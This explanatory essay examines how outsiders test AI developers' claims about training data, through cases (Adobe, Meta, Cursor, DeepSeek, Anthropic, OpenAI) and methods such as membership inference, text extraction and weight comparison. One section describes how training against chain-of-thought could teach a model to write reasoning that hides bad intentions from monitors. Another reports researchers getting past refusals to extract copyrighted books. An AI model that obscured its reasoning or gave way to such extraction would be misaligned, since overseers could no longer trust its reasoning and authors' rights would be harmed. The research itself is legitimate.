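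In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that some of Firefly's training images had come from those competitors. Adobe Stock accepts AI-generated pictures, and some contributors had used Midjourney to make theirs. Bloomberg cited statements in Adobe's own Discord group, according to The Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*. Anyone in the group could read those statements, but Adobe had left the information out of its presentations to customers.

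Adobe did not deny that Firefly was trained partly on Midjourney images. Shibu reports in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that the company said AI images made up only about 5% of the training set and that moderators check every image submitted to Adobe Stock. Nobody outside Adobe can check the percentage. Contributors had to declare that they had made an image with AI, but not which generator they had used, so Adobe could count the AI images but may not know how many came from Midjourney.

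The Decoder wrote that training Firefly on Midjourney images contradicted Adobe's claim to train only on public-domain content and content it had the rights to. That goes a little too far, because contributors had licensed the images to Adobe, so "mainly Adobe Stock" was still literally true. But the claim was incomplete, because Adobe was selling Firefly as a model that did not depend on scraped work and did not mention that part of its library did so indirectly. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard professor of copyright and advertising law, told Bloomberg that Adobe did not have to say what it trained on as long as it wasn't misleading consumers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024) reports that she also said the AI images undermined the idea that Firefly was unique.

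### Meta's books, and how a lawsuit produces evidence

In its early 2023 paper on the first Llama model, Meta named two collections of books in the training data: Project Gutenberg, which offers works that are out of copyright, and Books3, a set of pirated books. That July, the novelist Richard Kadrey and other authors sued Meta, citing the paper. Meta's later descriptions were vaguer. When it released Llama 3 in April 2024, it said that it had collected all the training text "from publicly available sources".

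In an American civil case, each side can make the other hand over evidence before trial, a process called discovery. Lawyers can demand documents, emails, code and data. They can also require the other side to admit or deny specific statements, and question its employees under oath. If a company objects, a judge decides, and can punish it for disobeying an order or destroying evidence. Lawyers can therefore obtain records that a developer would not publish, often written by employees who did not expect outsiders to read them.

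Developers can be slow and reluctant to disclose their training data, even in a lawsuit. Authors suing Meta asked it to admit that the publicly available data behind its Llama models included copyrighted works. Meta denied one such request on the ground that it did not know whether certain text matched the copies deposited with the US Copyright Office, according to a December 2024 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Even a thin disclosure gives lawyers something specific to request, and the authors used Meta's papers this way. They demanded data mentioned in particular sections of the Llama 2 and Llama 3 papers, and the judge told both sides to write another letter about that demand.

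Most of what a company hands over in a lawsuit stays confidential. The public sees it only if one side attaches it to a court filing and the judge refuses to keep the filing secret. In January 2025 Meta asked to black out large parts of such filings. Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) rejected most of the request and warned that if Meta made another request that broad, "all materials will simply be unsealed". In the order, he quoted a Meta employee who worried that press coverage of the company's use of "a dataset we know to be pirated, such as LibGen" could weaken its position with regulators.

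Library Genesis (LibGen) is an online library of millions of pirated books. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) describes newly public filings in which authors suing Meta alleged that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved using LibGen for training, and that an employee had admitted removing copyright information from the files. These are one side's descriptions of documents that its lawyers selected. The claim that Meta removed the information to "conceal widespread copyright infringement" is the suing authors' interpretation, and a reader would need the full documents to judge it.

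The central fact has held up better, since *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) established that Meta got the books from shadow libraries. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case describes the issue as whether a developer may train on books "obtained from internet shadow libraries". In June 2025 Judge Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on the plaintiffs' books was fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. The plaintiffs cannot appeal yet because the judge decided in July 2026 to wait until the issue could be appealed together with other cases, according to Law360's page on *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

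Meta's description of Llama's training data as "publicly available" was another incomplete claim. Meta could argue that it was true, since anyone can download a book from LibGen, but the phrase covers both government websites and pirated novels, and most readers would not have guessed that the data included the novels. Correcting the claim took eighteen months of litigation, which was possible only because the authors had a copyright claim. A researcher who was only curious about the data could not have demanded the documents, and they might never have come out if the parties had settled early.

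### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, an American company that sells an AI tool for programmers, released a coding model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming its base model. Users noticed references to Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor for an explanation. Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest.

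A rough calculation can test that reply. Moonshot has reported 32 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion training tokens for Kimi K2.5, including the tokens used to train the earlier model it was built on. Training it therefore took about 6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion, or 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If this was a quarter of the total, Cursor's own training made up the other three quarters, or about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. At the rate of useful computation per chip that DeepSeek achieved with V3, and a rent of $2 per chip-hour, Cursor's training would have cost about $28 million. The real cost was probably higher, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. A company of Cursor's size could afford that, so the statement is believable, but only Cursor has the records to confirm it.

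Even if the figure is accurate, a quarter of the compute didn't necessarily produce a quarter of the model's ability. Cursor started its training from a model that could already write code, and nobody knows how well the same training would have worked on a weaker one.

Cursor's launch material was incomplete, but the problem was milder than Adobe's because Cursor left out its base model rather than describing it wrongly. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* points out that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are now major suppliers of powerful open models that other companies can customise. An American company may have commercial reasons not to advertise that it built on a Chinese model. Cursor's secrecy didn't last. Its next model, Composer 2.5, was also built on Kimi K2.5, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a later review from DeepLearning.AI, mentions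 this as an ordinary product detail.

### DeepSeek and other companies' models

Cursor admitted what it had done, but the accusations that DeepSeek distilled American models are still unresolved. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' answers. In February 2026 it told the House select committee on China that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using fraudulent accounts to hold more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, including some in which Claude graded answers against a scoring guide. The unnamed US official who said that DeepSeek had used banned Blackwell chips also told Reuters that DeepSeek's forthcoming model had probably relied on distillation. According to Arab News's version of the story, this claim echoed the two companies'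 allegations, so it may not be independent of them.

DeepSeek gave its most detailed answer earlier, when *Nature* reviewed its paper on the reasoning model R1. The journal published DeepSeek's exchange with the referees. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. It acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, so it had taken in AI-generated text that was already online. In the material published with the paper, DeepSeek also said it had noticed many answers from OpenAI's models on some of those pages.

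Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face and one of the referees, could not be completely sure that R1 had learned nothing from OpenAI's answers. But he noted that other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's method and got results good enough to suggest that those answers weren't needed. That is useful evidence about the method, though it doesn't establish what DeepSeek did. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* quotes the remark that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand" by submitting to peer review. The company did disclose the design of the training, but on distillation the referees had its written answer and no access to its data.

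DeepSeek's denial and the 2026 accusations could both be true. The denial covers R1, released in January 2025, while the accusations mostly concern DeepSeek's later work. They also describe different practices. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had copied no reasoning from OpenAI. That does not rule out having Claude grade a model's answers, which uses Claude to train the model without copying Claude's reasoning examples.

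It is hard to tell from a finished model whether its developer deliberately trained it on another model's outputs. People have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since late 2022, so large web crawls now collect some of them. When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users found that it sometimes introduced itself as ChatGPT. A model could learn to do this from web text or from thousands of ChatGPT answers that its developer had bought and trained it on.

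The amount of copied text doesn't settle the question either. If one in every thousand of Larkfield's 2 trillion training tokens came from web pages with ChatGPT answers on them, the company would have collected 2 billion such tokens by accident. If it had instead saved 2,000 tokens from each of 150,000 exchanges with a competitor's model, it would have only 300 million. The smaller set could still affect the model more, because Larkfield could choose the questions and use the answers in post-training, but the weights don't record at which stage the model learned something.

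Some cases fall in between. A developer might download a public collection of ChatGPT conversations without asking who made it, or know that its web crawl is full of such text and decide not to filter it out. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are DeepSeek's competitors as well as its accusers, have logs showing which accounts asked what. These could be strong evidence that someone broke the companies' terms of use, but they don't show what happened to the answers afterwards. Only DeepSeek's own data would show that. Because each side controls part of the evidence, outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's claim.

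### Anthropic's reward errors

Anthropic found an error in its own training that outsiders had almost no chance of discovering. Its models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic intended to hide this reasoning from the program that scores the model's work during reinforcement learning, but the error exposed it. If the score depends on the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, and people who read it for signs of bad intentions could then miss them.

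Anthropic's April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical document about the model and its safety tests, disclosed that the scoring code had accidentally received the model's reasoning in roughly 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. According to AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the company said it was unsure how much this had affected the model. The same error had affected the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 before Anthropic noticed it.

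Anthropic had already reported a different error of this kind. In the system card for Opus 4.6, released in February, it said that the scoring system had seen some of the model's reasoning in far fewer episodes, mostly near the end of training. That account was incomplete because Anthropic did not yet know that a larger error was affecting the same model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists both errors, along with a miscommunication about similar exposure in the training of Claude Opus 4. Redwood, an AI safety research nonprofit, argues that Anthropic should have changed its development process after the first error so that it could not happen again.

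The case counts as an honest mistake. Anthropic gained nothing by reporting that a training safeguard had failed, which makes the admission fairly credible. It also corrected the Mythos card the day after release, adding a dated list of changes. One change removed a quotation credited to Mythos that came from Opus 4.6. Even so, the 8% is Anthropic's own count from its own logs. The February card also shows the limits of self-correction, since a developer can report only the errors it has noticed.

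### Two disputes over users' unpublished work

In autumn 2026 two groups of researchers asked whether an AI company had benefited from work they had shared privately with its models. The first case concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but collaborated in a personal capacity, had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. On 8 September, when the two had just released results on closely related equations, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents running on an internal model had solved the version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

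Buckmaster asked OpenAI's staff whether the model had seen those drafts. They replied that the model did not look up user data. When Buckmaster asked again about training, they did not answer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Buckmaster does not know whether OpenAI used the drafts and has not accused the company of doing so.

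OpenAI has denied it twice. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public, and that "no specific user data was accessed". It thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data derived from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The next evening it went further in a statement to the *New York Times*, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, ruling out any effect on the system, through training or otherwise, from what Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months.

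The second statement is stronger but covers less. It is only about Buckmaster's prompts, while the first was about both mathematicians' usage. It also goes back only to early July, although the project had been running for most of a year. The two statements are therefore compatible. The two months covered by the second statement include the most important period, since Buckmaster dates the pair's breakthrough to 15 August. OpenAI may have chosen the two-month limit because its systems take longer than that to turn prompts into training data, but this is a guess.

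OpenAI's best argument is that the proofs differ. Its agents also solved a related problem, on the Euler equations, without the outside force that Buckmaster and Alpöge had used. OpenAI says it gave different groups of agents every version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which would explain why some tried the version with a force. Buckmaster found that choice suspicious because so few people were working on it, but the idea had already been published. According to Quanta Magazine, both teams relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so similar methods are weak evidence of copying. The dates are of little help either, because OpenAI started training the internal model on 28 August, after the breakthrough, and was still training it while the agents worked.

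OpenAI also says it started the project on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the great open problems in mathematics. Knowing that a problem can be solved is useful in itself, and examining the training data would not reveal that OpenAI had heard the rumours.

The second dispute is over a biological discovery. On 23 September, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the enzyme system with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published this, but it had shared unpublished information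 with Claude while writing code and drafting papers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mestre raised a concern with the *New York Times* that Anthropic had used the information to train later models.

Anthropic answered that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", that its molecular biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. This denial is broader than either of OpenAI's because it has no time limit and no exception for de-identified data. It concerns what Anthropic did rather than what it was allowed to do, since the consumer terms it introduced in 2025 allowed it to train on the chats of users who left a setting switched on. Mestre stopped using Claude anyway, according to Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026).

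Mestre later told CNN that he was not alleging deliberate copying and could not demonstrate it. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. This challenges Anthropic's account of how the agents worked, and the company's technical report gives it a little support. The search ran without human intervention, but in the analysis that followed, researchers gave the directions and Claude wrote and ran the code. There is also an innocent explanation for the overlap. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field already knew about these systems.

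An outsider has no practical way to confirm either company's denial. Finding one distinctive passage from a document in a model's output can be enough to show that the developer used it, but ruling that out would require searching everything the developer trained on, including material derived from users' conversations, such as summaries, ratings or practice problems. This material might pass on an idea without any of the original wording. Statistical tests for training data could easily miss this because they look for signs that a model was trained on a particular text, so a negative result would prove little. Outsiders also could not query OpenAI's model, because the company had not released it.

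The researchers are in a similar position. Their drafts were private, so other people cannot easily check how closely the companies' results match them. Anyone comparing the two would need access to both sets of records, and would have to consider that two groups working from the same published papers may reach the same result independently.

### Who found the errors

In four of these cases, there is now a reasonably firm account of what the developer left out or got wrong.

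| Developer's account | Who exposed the gap | Approximate time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe on Firefly's training images | Journalists, from posts on Adobe's Discord group | One year |
| Meta on Llama 3's training text | Authors' lawyers, through discovery | Nine months |
| Cursor on Composer 2 | Users of the product | Days |
| Anthropic on the training of Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | Two months |

Users were the quickest because the evidence was in a product they already had. They could find a leftover name but could not check Cursor's statement about the share of compute. Journalists depended on Adobe having discussed its data publicly. The authors' lawyers got access to much more of a company's records than anyone else. The nine months understate their work because their lawsuit was already nine months old when Meta released Llama 3. Anthropic's error was in the internal workings of a training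 run, which only its own staff could inspect.

All four gaps were found because someone with a reason to look had access to a record. In the disputes over distillation and users' work, nobody outside DeepSeek, OpenAI or Anthropic has had such access, so the lack of a proven error is very weak evidence that the companies' statements are true.

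## Evidence recovered from the finished model

A developer can keep its emails, contracts and logs private, but anyone who can use its model can look for traces of the training in it. What they can find depends on their access. A chat window gives them only text. Some paid interfaces also report the probability the model assigned to each token. With downloaded weights, outsiders can calculate the probability the model assigns to any text and compare the weights with those of other models.

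These methods mostly test claims about data and base models. Suppose a publisher wants to know whether its own titles were among the books that Larkfield left out of its list of sources.

### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Training makes the training text more probable, so a model should give a slightly higher probability to a text it trained on than to a similar text it didn't. The simplest version of the test calculates the average loss per token:

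loss(x) = −(1/T) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | all earlier tokens)]

Here x is a text of T tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigns to a token given the tokens before it. The tester flags the text as a member of the training data if its loss is below a chosen threshold. The test requires token probabilities, which chat products rarely show.

The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. Loosening the threshold for flagging a text increases both. Researchers often summarise the trade-off as an AUC, which is the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random other text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

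A test with a low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Say the publisher has 10,000 documents and Larkfield trained on 500 of them. A test that detects 5% of the documents used in training, at a 1% false positive rate, would correctly flag 25 documents. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,500, which is 95 documents. Only 25 of the 120 flagged documents, about one in five, would have been in the training data, and the publisher could not tell which.

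### Why early results misled

Several papers in 2023 and early 2024 reported much better detection than this. Nobody outside the developer has a list of what a commercial model trained on, so most of these papers treated old documents as members and documents written after the model's training as non-members. WikiMIA, a widely used test set, took its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023.

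*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed a problem with the published attacks by comparing them with "blind" classifiers, which did not use the model. On WikiMIA, at a false positive rate of 5%, the best published attack had found 43.2% of the members. Checking whether a text mentioned dates from 2023 or later found 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words found 94.7%. The blind methods beat the best published result on all eight test sets. Even texts written a month apart could be told apart by their wording. Physics and computing papers from March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times more likely than February's to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a conference template. The published attacks may therefore have been detecting only the age of a text, not whether the model was trained on it.

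Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, avoided the problem by using the Pythia models, whose developers trained them on part of a public dataset, the Pile, and held back the rest. Members and non-members therefore came from the same sources and period. Across five attacks and models of up to 12 billion parameters, the AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. The researchers give two main reasons. A large model is usually trained on each document about once, among billions of others, so one document leaves little trace. Members and non-members can also share text, because people quote and repeat one another. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data.

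Membership is also fuzzy in the other direction, because a developer can train on a light paraphrase of a document, which keeps the content but no longer matches the original string. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership "a blurred target" for this reason. When Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in actual training documents, the attacks classified the altered versions as non-members, often with more confidence than they classified real non-members.

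### The false positive rate nobody can measure

The publisher's example simply assumed a false positive rate of 1%. In a real dispute someone would have to establish that number, and Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that for a commercial model this is impossible. The rate they have in mind is

false positive rate = Pr[the test flags x | the model trained on everything except x]

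To estimate it, the publisher would have to retrain Larkfield's model many times on the same data minus one document, and the publisher has neither the data nor the money to do that.

The usual substitutes also have problems. Newer documents differ in date and topic, as they did in WikiMIA. Comparing documents from just before and just after the model's cutoff reduces that difference, but it only helps people who published in that short window, and the developer may have last collected data from the source years before the cutoff. Some researchers have suggested that authors use their unpublished drafts as the comparison. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random from a list where "Leo Osborne" is as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia and fan sites would still give the Harry Potter version a higher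 probability, because those sites use the name from the published book.

An author can avoid all this by planting a canary, a random string hidden in a page before the developer collects it. If the author draws the string from N equally likely candidates and later ranks all N by how probable the model makes them, then

false positive rate ≤ k / N

where k is the rank needed to count as a hit. With a million candidates, the chance that the planted string lands in the top ten by luck is at most one in 100,000. This needs no retraining, because the author did the random drawing and knows the odds. It does nothing for books that are already in print, though, and a developer that cleans its web pages carefully may delete the string. Watermarks, which shift an author's choice of words according to a secret rule, rest on the same idea.

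Weak results could also mean that researchers had been using weak attacks. The strongest known attacks compare the target with reference models trained with and without the document, which few people can afford to do for a language model. To test this possibility, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models of between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The attacks beat guessing, but under realistic training conditions the AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the 1-billion-parameter model. The attacks worked better when models were trained repeatedly on the same data, with the AUC for a smaller model rising to 0.797 after ten passes.

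Of the 1,000 texts that the attack scored highest on one of these models, 713 were members. Picking 1,000 texts at random would have found about 500, because half of all the texts in the experiment were members. If only one text in twenty had been a member, as in the publisher's example, about 12% of the texts scoring above the same cut-off would have been members.

### One document and a dozen

A more recent experiment came closer to the retraining that Zhang and colleagues say an outsider would need. The Allen Institute for AI has published the weights, data and training order of its model OLMo 2 1B, so anyone with enough chips can repeat a stage of its training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the 50-billion-token middle stage with some documents swapped in. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty,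 then randomly chose one document from each pair to include in the training. For comparison, they used the institute's own run, which had the same data in the same order apart from the swaps.

Training left a trace in the model, since among documents it had seen exactly once, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. But the gain varied so much between documents that it rarely showed whether a particular one was a member. With one threshold for all documents and a 1% false positive rate, the researchers' main test caught 3.8% of members, even with a near-perfect reference model that no outsider would have. In the publisher's example, that would be 19 true hits and 95 false ones. Tests that used only the target model were close to guessing, with AUCs between 0.52 and 0.57.

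Some documents are easier to detect than others. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of text, they detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Repetition also made documents easier to detect. For scientific papers, detection at the same false positive rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, although the last figures rest on only about 100 pairs each.

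Training on a whole collection is much easier to detect than training on a single document, because random variation averages out. Thirteen matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the set, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The test needed 14 pairs when it used a reference model that the institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it used only the published checkpoint from before the training stage began.

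Banaei and colleagues warn against applying this method to just any 13 documents. The comparison works because each document has a partner that the model certainly never saw. Scientific papers that the researchers had held back from the model also became more probable, because it had trained on similar papers. That gain was almost twice the additional gain from training on a particular paper itself. A publisher without matched partners could easily conclude that Larkfield had trained on its thrillers when Larkfield had only trained on many other thrillers. Zhang and colleagues described this problem, and the result from the held-back papers shows how large it can be. The publisher would also need a close reference model, and nobody can train one for a closed commercial model whose data is secret.

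### Text that a model can recite

If a model can write out several pages of a novel word for word, the publisher doesn't need a delicate comparison of probabilities. There are too many other ways the text could have continued. Zhang and colleagues put this roughly as

false positive rate ≲ prompts tried / plausible continuations

If a passage could continue in a billion equally likely ways and the tester tries 1,000 prompts, the chance of getting the real continuation by luck is about one in a million. A passage of several hundred words has so many plausible continuations that coincidence is not a serious explanation for a match. This reasoning holds only if the prompt does not contain the answer and the passage is distinctive, since a model can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" correctly without having been trained on any particular document.

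Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this to 200 books and 14 models with downloadable weights. All the books came from Books3, the pirated collection that Meta named in its first Llama paper. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50:

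p = p(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × p(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × p(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

A passage counted as memorised if p was at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict because p is the product of 50 next-token probabilities. To reach it, the model has to give the correct token an average probability of about 87% at each step.

To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the same procedure on books that the models could not have seen. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained, nothing outside the copyright notice and some popular quotations had a probability above a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Phi-4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. It could complete four short passages from one Books3 title, including a piece of the King James Bible and a line from a Barack Obama speech, which it had presumably learned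 elsewhere. Extraction therefore shows that the words were in the training data, but not which copy the developer used or whether the developer had a licence.

Memorisation was very uneven. Llama 3.1 70B could complete only about 0.6% of passages drawn at random from Books3, and Cooper and colleagues could extract under 2% of the text of most of the 200 books. Yet they could extract 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting passages that the model would produce at least once in 100 tries. They also got it to generate nearly the whole book from the first few words. From the unique passages they could extract from other models, they concluded that early DeepSeek, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models had very likely trained on at least parts of some books in the collection, although the developers had not disclosed this.

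Those calculations need the weights. Commercial models return only text, and their developers train them to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four that were on sale in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening words of a book, asked the model to go on, and counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while the researchers had to get past refusals in the other two. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

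| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost of the main extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a ranking. It shows how cheaply strong evidence can be obtained when a model has memorised the text. As a control, the researchers used a novel published at the end of July 2025, too late for any of the four models to have trained on it, and the procedure failed every time. For most of the other books, it recovered 10% or less of the text. The figure for GPT-4.1 is low because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a refusal doesn't mean the model hasn't memorised the rest, and they recovered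 different text when they started from other chapters.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, can also make a model reproduce memorised text, and several developers sell it as a service. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books and then tested whether they would reproduce others, using 81 test books in all. Recited text is evidence only if it comes from the earlier training, since a model may also repeat what the tester has just taught it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), a commentary prompted by that work, stresses this distinction and gives an example in which fine-tuning ChatGPT through the public service yielded pieces of *New York Times* articles from its original training.

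Membership inference can identify training texts that are impractical to extract. Hayes and colleagues correctly identified 713 members, none of which was practical to extract. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the text once. The publisher should still try extraction first, because it gives far better evidence when it works, but should expect it to fail on most titles.

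### Tokenizers and knowledge cutoffs

Developers also say how much of their text was code or in languages other than English. Outsiders can estimate this from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. To build one, developers usually start with single characters or bytes as tokens, find the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, and merge it into a new token. They repeat this many thousands of times. The finished tokenizer lists the merges in order, so it preserves a ranking of what was common in the sample.

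In 2024 Jonathan Hayase and colleagues worked backwards from this list. They took samples of English, French, Python code and so on, and looked for the mixture in which every merge would have been the most frequent pair at its turn. At each step the unknown shares have to satisfy

Σ shareᵢ × countᵢ(chosen pair) ≥ Σ shareᵢ × countᵢ(any other pair)

where i runs over the kinds of text. Thousands of such conditions leave little room for the shares to vary. The researchers estimated that the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was 39% non-English, and that about 60% of the text behind GPT-3.5's was code. OpenAI had published neither figure. The method needs only the tokenizer, which many developers release even for closed models.

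Later work has used tokenizers to look for specific kinds of content. In 2025 Qingjie Zhang and colleagues found that more than 23% of the longer Chinese tokens in recent GPT models referred to pornography or online gambling, which suggests that OpenAI had filtered its Chinese web text poorly. Such findings are good evidence about the text used to build the tokenizer but only suggestive about the data used to train the model, because the two can differ. A developer can also take over someone else's tokenizer, as Meta partly did for Llama 3, in which case the merges reflect another company's text.

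Developers also state a knowledge cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. In 2024, Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues tested such dates by calculating the probability a model assigned to successive versions of the same Wikipedia pages. The date of the most probable version is the model's effective cutoff, which often differed from the stated one. The researchers traced the difference to causes that did not involve deception. New web crawls contain many old copies of pages, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small changes. A stated cutoff can therefore be accurate for the newest document but misleading about most of the others.

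This method needs token probabilities, but a simpler one works through a chat window. LLMLagBench, a 2025 benchmark, asks models about dated events to find when their knowledge declines. If a model knows details of an event after its stated cutoff with web search turned off, at least some of its training data came from after that date. Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI had already acknowledged that GPT-4's training included some data from after its official cutoff. Ignorance of an event before the cutoff shows very little, because models forget or never learn most of what they are trained on.

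### Comparing weights, and the Pangu dispute

Users discovered that Cursor had built on Kimi K2.5 from a name left in the product. If both models' weights are public, outsiders can check for a copied base model by comparing the weights. Training starts from random numbers, and two models that start from different random numbers end up with very different weights even if they train on the same data. Further training changes the weights much less, so if a developer fine-tunes someone else's model and calls it new, its weights will usually nearly match the original's.

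In summer 2025, Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had derived it from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The two models differ in size and design, so HonestAGI could not compare them weight by weight. It instead measured how widely the weights were spread in each layer's attention matrices, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another, and compared how this spread changed from the first layer to the last. It reported a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns.

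Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation, saying it had not built Pangu by further training another company's model. It said the design contained important innovations of its own and that it had trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It acknowledged that some of the code drew on open-source projects and said it had followed their licences. Someone who claimed to work at the lab then posted anonymously, accusing it of copying but offering nothing an outsider could check.

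The correlation of 0.927 measures similarity, not the probability that Huawei copied. The analysis reduced billions of weights to a few numbers per layer, and if the spread tends to rise with depth in most models, unrelated models will correlate strongly too. HonestAGI presented other pairs of models as less similar, but it compared too few to establish how often independent developers would reach 0.927 by chance. The result justified further investigation but was far from proof. Huawei's denial was no easier to verify, because the company published no training records to support it.

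A test with a known error rate already existed. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, published in February 2025, Sally Zhu and colleagues used the fact that the order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary. If two developers trained their models independently, neuron 17 in one has no special connection with neuron 17 in the other, and shuffling one model's neurons should make the pair neither more nor less similar on average. If one model descends from the other, the original order will stand out. The tester makes N shuffled copies, counts the number m that match the other model at least as well as the original order does, and calculates

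p = (1 + m) / (1 + N)

If none of the 999 copies matches as well as the original, p is 0.001, so independent models would give such a result at most once in 1,000 tests. The researchers tested all 210 pairs from 21 open models this way and correctly identified every related pair.

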